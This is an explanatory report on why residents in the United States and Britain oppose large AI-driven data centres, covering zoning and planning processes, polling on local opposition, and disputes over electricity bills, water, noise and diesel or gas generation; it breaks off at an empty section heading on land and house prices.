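# Local opposition to data centres in the United States and the United Kingdom

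## Large data centres and the permissions they need

Data centres are buildings full of computers that run websites, store files and do the calculations behind artificial intelligence (AI). Companies have built them for decades, mostly with little public attention. In the past few years, developers have proposed far more and far bigger ones. Residents in the United States and the United Kingdom have begun to fight these proposals at council meetings and through planning objections, votes and court cases.

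Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched transcripts of US local government meetings and found that the share mentioning data centres rose from under 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% in spring 2026. By October 2026, local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 measures limiting data centres, from temporary pauses to bans. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, dates 534 of these measures to 2026. In Britain, ministers responded to growing local opposition in October 2026 with a voluntary "Data Centre Covenant", which encourages developers to meet tests on local benefit (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament).

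### The building and the people around it

A data centre mainly contains servers (the computers themselves), storage drives, networking equipment, cooling systems and backup power, according to the National League of Cities' *A Primer for Local Governments* (2025). Servers turn electricity into heat, so they need cooling. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* (2026), a note from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, estimates that cooling takes around a third of a data centre's energy. Cooling systems vary in how much water they use, and some use very little. Large sites usually have their own substation, which reduces high-voltage power to a level the equipment can use. They also keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and can have dozens or even hundreds of them.

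The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, because the power a site can draw determines how much computing it can hold. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The industry calls its largest sites "hyperscale", and the size this term refers to has increased. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025), an article for American planners, puts older hyperscale connections at 20–50 MW. US utilities now receive requests for 300–1,000 MW for a single campus, and 300 MW is roughly the average draw of 250,000 American homes. British proposals have grown too. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026) lists plans for 148 MW and 150 MW in Cardiff, 200 MW in Newport and 349 MW on Anglesey.

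AI is the main reason for the jump. It needs far more computation than ordinary cloud services and runs on servers packed with graphics processing units, chips that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity today, and the government expects the country to need around 6 GW by 2030. Paulley, of the law firm Gowling WLG, cites figures from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, showing that about 140 proposed schemes could together need up to 50 GW, more than the country's current peak demand. Many will probably never be built. In the United States, some developers file the same proposal in several towns at once to see which approves it fastest or offers the best incentives, so a count of proposals overstates how much will be built.

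A data centre project involves several parties. A landowner, often a farmer, sells or leases the site. A developer secures the land, power and permissions. The operator, which runs the computers, may be the same company as the developer, as with Meta in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, or a tenant whose name becomes public much later. A utility supplies the electricity and strongly influences when the site can open. The council, or its American equivalent, decides how the land can be used, often alongside a separate economic development agency that works to attract investment. Residents have no formal role until someone is required to notify or hear them, and when that happens depends on the planning system.

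### Zoning and planning permission

Most American local governments use zoning, which divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026) explains how zoning applies to data centres under Virginia law. If a district's list includes data centres outright, the developer can build "by right". Planning staff check the design against standards such as height and distance from the boundary, but nobody votes on the project. Elected officials cannot refuse it and may not know about it until staff have approved it. If the list includes data centres only as a "special use", the developer needs a permit. In Virginia, that often means published notice, hearings and a public vote, and the permit can carry conditions such as a limit on water use. If the list leaves data centres out, the developer has to seek a rezoning,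 which is a vote to put the land in a different district.

Disputes in the United States are often about whether the project needs a vote. Rules vary even within a state. According to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet 3* (2025), Fairfax County in Virginia allows data centres by right in some industrial and commercial zones, while the city of Harrisonburg has removed that right and requires a special permit. Some places have no zoning. Many zoning codes don't mention data centres, so staff have to decide whether one counts as, say, a warehouse.

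In April 2024 the city council of Menomonie, Wisconsin, voted unanimously to include data centres in the definition of "warehousing" in its land-use rules. The city had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a data centre company two months earlier, but did not tell the public about a $1.6 billion proposal until July 2025. Wisconsin Watch (2026), a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed these events. The council reversed the definition in January 2026 after residents objected.

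A council that dislikes what its code allows can change it. Many first adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications while they write new rules. Fourteen of the 42 local measures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) are moratoria, and the stated reason is nearly always that the code does not yet cover data centres. A moratorium does not always apply to the project that prompted it. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for sites of 20 MW or more for 180 days, but two projects already in permitting continued under the old rules.

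In the United Kingdom, by contrast, nearly all building needs planning permission, which the authority grants or refuses case by case. Dembski and O'Brien (2023), in *The quest for certainty*, trace the English system to an Act of 1947. A council publishes a local plan, but the plan is only indicative. The council judges each application on its merits against the plan and any other relevant planning matter, so the owner of a field that the plan marks for industry still has to apply. Exceptions include Local Development Orders, which grant permission in advance for particular kinds of building in a particular area. But nearly every large data centre in Britain involves an application that people can argue over. In England, ministers rather than councils decide some of these applications. Scotland and Wales run their own planning systems.

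*An International Perspective on the U.S. Zoning System* (Cheshire, 2023) describes the American system as relatively rule-based and the British one as "highly discretionary". That seems right as a description of each system's default, but the two differ less for large data centres than for most buildings. Cheshire notes that rezonings are increasingly common in the US, and DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) says that large campuses typically need a rezoning, a special permit or some other discretionary approval. An American board's vote on a rezoning is quite similar to an English planning committee's decision. The remaining difference is that some American projects never reach a vote, and Nichols warns that their neighbours may learn nothing "until the bulldozers roll".

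### From land option to construction

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW campus outside a small American town. This campus is hypothetical, but the cases compared with it are real. Recent projects have used 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, so the developer needs about 150 to 450 acres and looks at farmland near a high-voltage line.

The developer begins by asking the utility how much power it could deliver and by when, and by approaching landowners. It offers to pay them now for an option, which is the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. The developer can then drop the project at little cost if it can't get the power or the permission. It often works through a newly formed company with a generic name and asks everyone it talks to for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a farmer named Grosser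 who refused to sign one. Local officials spoke about the matter at a public meeting five months later.

For the next year or so the developer talks to the town's officials and development agency about water, roads, tax and zoning. Some of these talks lead to public votes, but an ordinary reader of the agenda would not recognise that they concern a data centre. In Beaver Dam the development agency signed an NDA on 1 December 2023 with a company called Balloonist LLC. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with another unknown company, Degas LLC, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Neither the agendas nor the minutes of those meetings mention a data centre. The agency announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, fourteen months after the NDA. In December 2025 Meta confirmed that it was the company involved.

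The invented developer now files for a rezoning, and the town publishes a notice of the hearing. Residents usually first hear of the project at this point. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of data centres in Georgia, found that residents frequently learn of a project only when a zoning notice appears or when journalists uncover filings under generic company names. The hearing may be close by then. Miklian looked for early local news coverage in 191 counties with a recent first project, and in 15 of them reporters had given the date of a coming hearing, vote or meeting. The median notice was 12 days. The sample is small and covers only places where a journalist was paying attention.

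Sometimes residents hear even later. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, a company signed NDAs with a state agency in late 2024 and with members of a local board in January 2026. The board approved the deal in April with little discussion, and residents got a town hall meeting in June, according to a timeline based on public records and broadcast by the public radio station KANW (2026). It is hard to know how typical this is, because journalists seek out secretive cases. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs behind four of the seven largest projects in its state. Janesville, one of those four cities, told the public in July 2025 that developers had approached it, two months before it signed anything, so an early announcement is possible. The industry argues that announcing sooner would show competitors where a company plans to invest, and that officials should first check whether a proposal is workable.

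A town can reject the whole campus until it votes to grant the permissions. After that, Miklian argues, the discussion tends to move to the terms. By then the developer has spent money on the land and on infrastructure agreements, and officials who support the project have earlier decisions to defend. A late campaign can still succeed. Staff in the Wisconsin village of DeForest worked with a developer for seven months before the public announcement in October 2025, and in January 2026, after residents had fought the plan, the village declared it not feasible.

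If the town board approves the hypothetical campus, the developer completes the purchase, gets its detailed site plans and building permits, and starts work. Each building takes about 12 to 18 months, with around 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Afterwards, a typical building of 250,000 square feet employs perhaps 50 people. Industry representatives gave these figures to JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, for its report *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). A full campus can go up in stages over a decade.

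In England, a large data centre project begins in much the same way. The developer needs an option on the land and a grid connection, and may then hold private talks with the council's planning officers, which government guidance encourages. Once the developer applies for planning permission, however, the law gives everyone a chance to comment. Formal consultation normally lasts 21 days, according to the government's guidance, *Consultation and pre-decision matters*. North Somerset Council's *Consultations and notifications* describes a typical approach: the council puts up a notice near the site or writes to adjoining properties, and large schemes are also advertised in a newspaper. English residents who missed any earlier publicity therefore also hear about the project late, but they hear before the decision, and the council must consider their comments.

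### What "opposition" can mean

"Opposition" can mean an unfavourable opinion, an organised objection or an action that changes what happens to a project, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of another.

In a survey of more than 3,200 American adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65% opposed a data centre in their local area. In Britain, POST cites a study by the trade body techUK in which 52% supported expanding data centres nationally and 44% supported it locally. Most people who hold these views will never attend a hearing, and many have no project nearby.

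Organised objection means putting the case to whoever decides, by speaking at the hearing, writing to the council, joining a campaign group or going to court. Researchers can measure it using meeting transcripts, objection letters, petitions and lists of campaign groups. Rauh and colleagues studied 1,707 US meetings that discussed data centres and classified speakers' remarks as positive or negative. Where only officials spoke, positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. Where members of the public did most of the talking, negative remarks led by about 60 percentage points. This is good evidence of a split between officials and the residents who attend, but weaker evidence about residents in general, because people with the time to attend, and homeowners in particular, speak at these meetings more than others do.

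A project's outcome can change through a refusal, a court ruling that cancels a permission, a new condition, a delay or a withdrawal. Evidence of these changes has to come from official decisions and from following projects over time. Of the 445 US counties with a restriction, 256 had no data centre project on record, so councils there were writing rules in advance, and their restrictions can't be counted as stopped projects. Cancellations can't all be attributed to opposition either, since a developer may give up because the funding or the grid connection failed.

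On 3 November 2026, voters in eight US states voted on 42 questions about data centres and chose the restrictive option every time. Thirty-two of the votes were binding and changed what a local government or developer could do. The other ten were advisory, which makes them closer to large opinion polls.

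## How many people object, in the United States and Britain

By the summer of 2026 about six in ten Americans opposed new data centres in their own area. British opinion is less clear, because surveys earlier in the year found more people in favour of a local data centre than against one, while two surveys from November found the opposite. In both countries, more people support building data centres somewhere in the country than in their own area.

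### American opinion

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) compares online surveys of registered voters from three dates. The polling company asked about building data centres across the United States, in respondents' local areas, and on property near their homes.

| Support / oppose | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
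| In the local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near the respondent's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

The April survey covered 2,702 voters and the December one 1,520. National support fell by 29 points over thirteen months, while the share with no view fell by only about 10. Most of the new opposition must therefore have come from people who would earlier have said they were in favour.

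The table also shows that in April 2026, support for building data centres was about 10 points higher for the country than for the local area. That gap is a rough estimate of how many people want data centres built, but somewhere else. It is small compared with the 53% who opposed building them nationally, so most Americans who object to a local data centre seem to object to the national build-out as well.

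*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers a later and shorter period. The centre asked adult citizens whether they would oppose or support building new data centres in their area. Opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in a sample of 1,320 surveyed between 16 June and 19 July. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the remaining quarter in the later survey neither supported nor opposed it.

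Views of AI barely changed in those months. In the summer survey, 39% expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade, statistically the same as in the spring, so a general turn against AI can't explain the 12-point rise. Heavy users of AI were also nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%) as people who had not used it in the past month (64%). But attitudes to AI do help predict who objects. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), slides from a British research firm, reports that Americans who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than others.

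Annenberg found that most Democrats (69%) and Republicans (54%) opposed a local data centre, as did 53% of independents. The parties are further apart on building data centres in the country as a whole. In Change Research's April survey, about half of Republicans supported it, compared with 23–24% of Democrats. Younger people are more likely to object. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed a local data centre, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over.

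In January 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 8,512 US adults about the effects of data centres instead of whether they supported them (*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, 2026). Far more people thought data centres were mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life of people nearby (30% to 6%). More thought they were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and tax revenue (23% to 12%). But a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centres, and around a fifth or more were unsure about each effect. Pew's follow-up, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), reports that opinion had worsened by September and that many people were still unsure or unfamiliar with the subject.

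### Why American polls disagree

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), while Annenberg found that 49% did. Gallup asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Respondents could strongly or somewhat favour or oppose it, and only about 2% gave no opinion. Annenberg let people answer "neither", and about 30% of its spring sample took no side.

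The mention of AI probably explains little of the gap. In April, Change Research tested two versions of its question. One said that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they "store information and process data". National opposition was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it, and the difference on local building was minimal.

The missing middle answer is therefore the likelier cause. Support was only 6 points higher in Gallup's poll than in Annenberg's. If the two samples were otherwise alike, this suggests that people without a firm view opposed a local data centre by more than three to one when they had to choose.

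Another two surveys show a similar pattern, with equal support for local building but different levels of opposition. In December 2025, Change Research found 36% in favour and 52% opposed. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from a survey of 1,000 registered voters in almost the same week, found 36% in favour, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. The 20-point difference in opposition may be because Navigator made it easier to answer "unsure". A Harvard/MIT poll a month earlier also found Americans divided but not overwhelmingly hostile, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*.

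In August 2026 three-quarters of 2,045 registered voters said they would oppose a data centre near where they lived, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Embold Research, an arm of Change Research, surveyed them by text message for Heatmap Pro. In November, just after the midterm elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition at 57%. The pollsters and the questions were different, so the 18-point gap should not be read as a fall in opposition.

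Most other polls from the summer fall in between. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) cites a June Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed a data centre in their community and 24% favoured one, close to the 65% opposition in the University of Virginia survey. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) is the low outlier, with 46% opposed and 26% in favour. Somewhere between just under half and three-quarters of Americans object to a local data centre, depending on how pollsters ask, and opponents outnumber supporters at both ends of that range.

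People who speak at public meetings are more one-sided than any of these samples. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments were negative. A councillor who took that as the balance of local opinion would overestimate the opposition, but would be right that opinion leans against data centres.

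### British opinion

Most people in Britain know very little about data centres. Focaldata's *Data Centres Have a Black Box Problem* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,000 UK adults said they knew what one was and could explain what it does. A quarter had never heard of them. In SEC Newgate's *Does Not Compute*, based on an online survey of 1,507 adults in March 2026, 89% said they knew little or nothing. When so many people are forming an opinion during the survey, the way a question describes a data centre can greatly affect their answers.

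The most favourable result comes from a YouGov survey of 2,124 adults for Cavendish Consulting, a communications firm. Peck (2026) reports in *Gen Z don't want data centres in their backyard* that 69% supported new data centres nationally and 10% opposed them, while 56% supported them locally and 21% opposed them. About half of the local opponents, then, did not object to building elsewhere in the country, a much larger share than in the American surveys.

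SEC Newgate, which advises data centre developers, asked people whether more data centres in their local area would be acceptable because they are "essential for the UK's future growth", or unacceptable even if they were essential. Sixty per cent chose the first answer and 40% the second. There was no neutral answer, and neither option suited people who doubted that data centres were essential. The 40% would still refuse after granting the industry's main argument, so the figure isn't comparable with Cavendish's 21%.

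Respondents had also read an explanation of data centres earlier in the questionnaire. SEC Newgate describes it as purposefully neutral. The text mentions rising electricity demand and modest employment, but it also says that data centres support the NHS and the financial system, and it omits household bills, noise and visual impact. The share who felt positive about data centres rose from 35% before the text to 61% after it. Some of that rise may be due to who was counted, because the first figure excludes the 14% who had never heard of data centres and the second includes them. The opinions of people who already felt negative hardly changed.

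Focaldata, a polling company, asked people about a data centre within five miles of their home. It found that 36% were supportive, 19% were opposed and 45% were neutral. Focaldata warns that a neutral answer may just mean that the person doesn't know enough to care.

In two newer surveys, more people opposed having a data centre in their local area than supported it. For *The Centre Cannot Hold*, ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland (2026) told people that data centres are large buildings full of computers that run things like websites, streaming and AI, then asked whether they would support or oppose having one in their local area. Ipsos ran the other survey with the BBC programme *Woman's Hour* on 18–23 November and reported it in *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026).

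| UK survey, local building | Date | Support | Oppose | No side taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Cavendish (Peck) | Earlier in 2026 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| SEC Newgate | March 2026 | 60% "acceptable" | 40% "not acceptable" | Not offered |
| Focaldata | Published April 2026 | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| ThinkLabour and colleagues | Published November 2026 | 20% | 39% | 41% |
| Ipsos | November 2026 | 16% | 53% | 31% |

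British opposition to data centres probably rose during 2026. The Focaldata and ThinkLabour surveys both offered a neutral answer and asked about somewhere close to home, and opposition was twice as high in the later survey. Sponsor bias doesn't obviously explain the difference, since ThinkLabour's writers favour technological change as a route to growth. The size of the shift is uncertain because no pollster has published results for the same British question at both dates.

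The British social pattern is similar to the American one. Generation Z was the least supportive age group in the Cavendish survey, with 44% in favour of a local data centre and 31% against. Green voters are the most hostile party group, with 56% opposed to a local data centre in ThinkLabour's survey. Labour voters were the most supportive, at 27%. Focaldata found in the spring that Conservative, Labour and Reform voters were all favourable on balance.

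In January and February 2026, SEC Newgate also surveyed 532 councillors who sit on planning committees in England. Only 22% were familiar with data centre applications, and 45% thought data centres were an acceptable use of land set aside for non-office employment. These councillors vote on applications, so their doubts may matter more to a developer than a national poll does.

### Sponsors and the effect of knowledge

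YouGov's Cavendish survey found 69% national support for building data centres in the UK. YouGov later polled 2,366 UK adults on 11–12 November 2026 for People vs Big Tech, a coalition of campaign groups. *Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026) reports that 64% of them opposed government plans to prioritise tripling the number of data centres. Opinion had probably worsened between the two surveys, but the questions also differ, and a person could accept some new data centres while rejecting a plan to triple them. The government forecasts three times as much AI-capable *capacity*, which need not mean three times as many buildings.

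Sponsors can also present nearly the same answer in opposite ways. In September 2025 the polling company Savanta surveyed 1,001 UK adults for a group of environmental organisations, and 78% said new data centres should be built only if renewable energy powers them. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025) treats this as a demand for regulation. Four months earlier YouGov had surveyed 2,070 adults for the agency Alpaca Communications, with backing from techUK. Peck's *Renewables key to public support for DCs, says report* gives support as 75% for data centres that run on renewable power, 40% for nuclear power and 20% for fossil fuels. The agency's report, *Powering the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), calls renewable energy the "single biggest lever of public support". Neither result shows how many people would accept a particular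 data centre powered by the ordinary grid.

Industry-side researchers often conclude that fewer people would object to data centres if they understood them better. Focaldata's regression analysis offers some support for this, since the people who knew most about what data centres are for were the most favourable to them. In the United States, however, Pew found that 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

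These findings can both be true, because knowing what a server does is different from having followed a local dispute in the news, and neither kind of knowledge may have caused the person's opinion. But the American evidence gives developers little reason to expect that publicity will help them. Change Research found that awareness grew during 2025, and support fell over the same period.

### Is strong opposition "uniquely American"?

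Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a study published in June 2026. The countries included the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). The question was about building more AI data centres, so it measures national opinion, not opinion about a particular site. Americans were the least supportive, at 26%. Support was roughly a third each in Britain, France and Germany, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to TechInformed. In its August slides, Public First called opposition to data centres "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment".

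The survey's support figures don't establish that. The United States had the lowest support, but only by a few points, and the three European countries were far closer to it than to India or Nigeria. American support also differed by party, and Public First itself says Democrats are a big part of the reason the country stands out. Low support can also mean indifference as easily as opposition. Among Focaldata's British respondents, only 36% were in favour of a data centre nearby, but just 19% were against.

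Opponents had also organised in Britain. CPRE, a charity that campaigns for the English countryside, is petitioning for a pause on data centres until the government has a plan for them (*Press the pause button on the data centre land crisis*). Peeroo and Wolf (2026), in *Responsible Data Centre Siting*, studied why residents of Potters Bar, a town north of London, oppose a scheme there. By November, Buller (2026), in *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK*, was asking whether local objectors and climate activists could win together, and reported that the AI industry thought it had 12 months to persuade the British public. Such campaigns show that Britain has committed opponents of data centres, but a petition or opposition in a single town is little evidence of how common they are.

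The November surveys are better evidence on that point. Ipsos found 53% local opposition in Britain, only slightly below the 57% Rasmussen found among American voters that month. On the national question, Palstra reports majorities against tripling data centres in Ireland (68%) and France (55%) as well as Britain, although a campaign coalition chose the wording. Public First's claim may have been right in August, but it no longer held by the end of November.

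Americans still object more strongly than Britons. In ThinkLabour's survey, 23% of Britons strongly opposed a data centre in their local area. Annenberg's figure for Americans in the summer was 44%. Both surveys let people choose neither side.

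## What residents object to, and how well each objection stands up

Most of the objections behind these polls are strong in some places and weak in others. Data centres have raised electricity costs in much of the eastern United States, but some rural utilities show no increase. A data centre can strain a town's water supply, though some use hardly any water. The complaint that data centres bring few permanent jobs is valid almost everywhere.

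### Electricity bills

A household's bill covers the running costs of power stations, payments that keep enough stations available when demand is highest, and the cost of the grid. A new data centre can raise all three. Grid operators switch on more expensive power stations to meet the extra demand, which raises the wholesale price for every buyer. If demand comes close to what the region's stations can supply, the price of keeping them available rises too. New lines and substations add to the grid charges that customers share.

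But a data centre also buys a lot of electricity, and part of what it pays can go towards costs that would exist without it. Suppose it pays 12 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). If supplying it costs 10 cents, the other 2 cents help to pay for the existing system, and other customers gain. If supplying it costs 15 cents, other customers pay the remaining 3 cents.

American researchers disagree about which effect has been larger. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, compared US states and found that data centres had lowered household prices. Because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, the researchers used only the data centre growth that they could predict from a 1947 plan for interstate highways. They argue that the plan has no other connection to today's electricity prices, once a state's population and economy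 are taken into account.

Two other teams studied utilities and found increases in power prices. EconoTimes summarises the MIT team's results in *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The other team, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centres and 42 utilities, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). Economists have also modelled wholesale prices (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, *Processing Power*, 2026) and future household costs in Texas (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, 2026).

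| Source | What it covers | Estimated effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Household prices by state, 2019–2024 | 6% lower |
| EconoTimes, on the MIT paper | Household prices by utility, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Nordqvist, on the Harvard/Penn paper | Household prices at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents per kWh higher |
| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale prices by 2025 | 6.9% higher nationally, 15% in northern Virginia |
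| Zhou and colleagues | Household costs in Texas if 38.9 GW of announced projects open by 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher |

For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, the Harvard/Penn estimate comes to $1.70 a month and the Texas forecast to $16.40.

The finding that prices fell deserves some caution. Watten and colleagues compare states in the same years, so their method can't detect a price rise that all states share. Kay and colleagues found that electricity trading spreads the effect on prices to regions with few data centres. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data centre growth, although Watten and colleagues used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers on the Watten study work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by the power industry. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if supply can't keep up with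 demand.

Supply is already tight in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 65 million people in 13 states, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in a later year, and the price depends partly on how much demand it forecasts. PJM's independent market monitor attributes 9% of the wholesale cost of power from January to July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to data centres, according to Utility Dive (2026). That would be about $10 a month for the same household if suppliers passed it all on. The monitor also attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four main auctions to data centres, according to a separate Utility Dive article. These figures include data centres that PJM expects but that have not been built yet.

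Elsewhere the objection can be much weaker. The MIT team found a 5.6% increase at investor-owned utilities but none at electricity cooperatives, which are owned by their customers and mostly serve rural areas. The Harvard/Penn team found smaller effects on households where the utility had experience serving large industrial customers. In California, new data centres add $1.45–2.30 per megawatt-hour in local congestion costs but do not change the system-wide energy price, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't blame the data centers*.

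The industry replies, correctly, that old equipment, storms and wildfires have also pushed up bills. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, found that average prices largely kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that varied by region.

Microsoft has also promised to seek rates that cover the cost of serving its data centres, and Anthropic has promised to pay for grid upgrades and cover price increases that its data centres cause. A promise limited to grid upgrades would leave out most of the added household cost in Texas, 68% of which Zhou and colleagues attribute to wholesale prices. In their model, building gas power stations near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents per kWh.

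In Britain, the argument is mostly about future bills. Data centres use around 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and Clark and colleagues expect their consumption to rise fourfold by 2030. Dumitriu (2026), in *Build the grid (and make data centres pay for it)*, argues that this extra demand could lower bills. British electricity use has fallen by 16% since 2000, so fixed costs are spread over fewer units, and data centres would add steady demand. Dumitriu cites an estimate by the energy analyst Robert Boswall that 6 GW of data centres would save consumers about £2 billion a year, and puts this at £69 per household.

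The household figure is probably too high, because it divides the £2 billion among some 29 million households, although businesses use most of the country's electricity. Boswall's *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* estimates the saving at £16–20 for an average household. Even that saving depends on the grid having spare capacity, because a data centre that runs all day also runs when demand peaks on winter evenings. It also depends on data centres paying the full tariff, but those in the government's AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for very large sites, will get cheaper energy.

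### Water

One cheap way to cool servers is to evaporate water, but the water is lost to the air, so the site has to keep drawing more. A closed-loop system reuses the same water and usually gets rid of the heat with fans and chillers, which need more electricity. A developer who promises to use little water may therefore need more power, so a council has to ask for both figures to judge the design.

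The objection to water use is strong when a site evaporates a lot of drinking water in a place that is short of it, and weak when the site uses a closed loop or recycled wastewater, or when supplies are plentiful. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that Amazon withdrew from Project Blue in Tucson, a desert city in Arizona, after residents objected to its cooling systems.

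Clark and Halsey also report that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 to train an AI model, about as much as seven golf courses use in a month. They estimate its electricity use that month at 110 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 100,000 homes. By those comparisons its electricity use was much more unusual than its water use, but that much water can still matter to a small town. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found that data centres led to sustained increases in the water that US counties take for public supply.

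In England, the Environment Agency analysed meter readings from around 200 data centres for 2024–25 and found that water use peaked clearly in summer. Alexander (2026) reports in *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand* that the agency sees this as a risk in London and the South East, where water is already scarce. A site with modest average water use over the year may need most of its water during a heatwave, when households are facing hosepipe bans.

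National forecasts for Britain are less reliable. The water companies' trade body says the government has not properly projected how much water AI will need (Collins, 2026, *UK AI data centers could be given water priority during heatwaves*). A government-backed group has forecast a massive water shortfall, but Adshead (2026, *Data dive*) argues that the group's dataset doesn't support the forecast.

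The industry mainly replies that its newer sites are efficient. Amazon reports using 0.12 litres of water per kWh of computing across its data centres worldwide. The Iowa figures, for a different company in a hot month, work out at about 0.4 litres per kWh, so a global average is a poor guide to how much water one site will use in July. Google has promised to use air cooling or recycled water where supplies are at high risk. Several companies also promise to "replenish" water, but they may restore it somewhere other than where they took it.

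### Noise

The fans and chillers in data centres hum day and night. The noise can be a real problem for residents even when it is within the legal limit, because of how sound is measured under most limits.

Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels (dB(A)), which adjust a reading to reflect how sensitive human ears are at each pitch. The adjustment subtracts about 26 decibels from a deep hum at 63 hertz and nothing from a sound at 1,000 hertz. A pure 63-hertz hum could therefore reach about 81 decibels before it broke a limit of 55 dB(A). Data centres produce a mixture of pitches, so the adjustment lowers their readings by less, but the low part of the sound still adds little to the reading. Walls and windows block high sounds better than low ones, so the sound that reaches a bedroom is often mostly hum.

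Many limits were also designed for noise that stops, such as parties or passing lorries, and a decibel reading does not show that a sound has continued for months. Ten identical fans are 10 decibels louder than one at the same distance, so a campus can become noisier as it adds buildings. British assessors often use the standard BS 4142, which compares a new sound with the existing background and adds a penalty if the new sound has a noticeable tone. This deals with part of the problem, but the standard still uses A-weighted readings.

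Noise from the same equipment may go unnoticed beside a motorway but dominate a quiet valley at night. Developers reply that they comply with noise limits and can fit quieter fans or barriers. Compliance is weak evidence that residents are not disturbed if the limit gives little weight to low-frequency sound. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, suggested in 2024 that the state explicitly allow local governments to set limits using low-frequency measures. A council can also ask for sound modelling before it approves a site, while the layout is still cheap to change.

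### Air pollution

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, both of which harm the lungs. How much pollution neighbours breathe depends mainly on how many hours the generators run. Most data centres run them only for tests and power cuts, and JLARC concluded that this infrequent use, together with existing regulation, largely limited the harm in Virginia. The industry makes the same argument, which is sound for a site with a reliable grid connection but weaker for a cluster of sites that could all start their generators in the same power cut.

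Gas turbines that supply a data centre's everyday power may run all year, unlike emergency generators. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) quotes a Reddit post saying that a plan in Independence, Missouri, included a 225 MW gas power station with 15 turbines for the first phase of a data centre. Britain may also see more of these turbines, because the government's voluntary Data Centre Covenant will allow "exceptionally strategic" data centres to use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Residents therefore need to know whether a generator is for emergencies or daily use, and how many years it will operate.

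### Land, views and house prices

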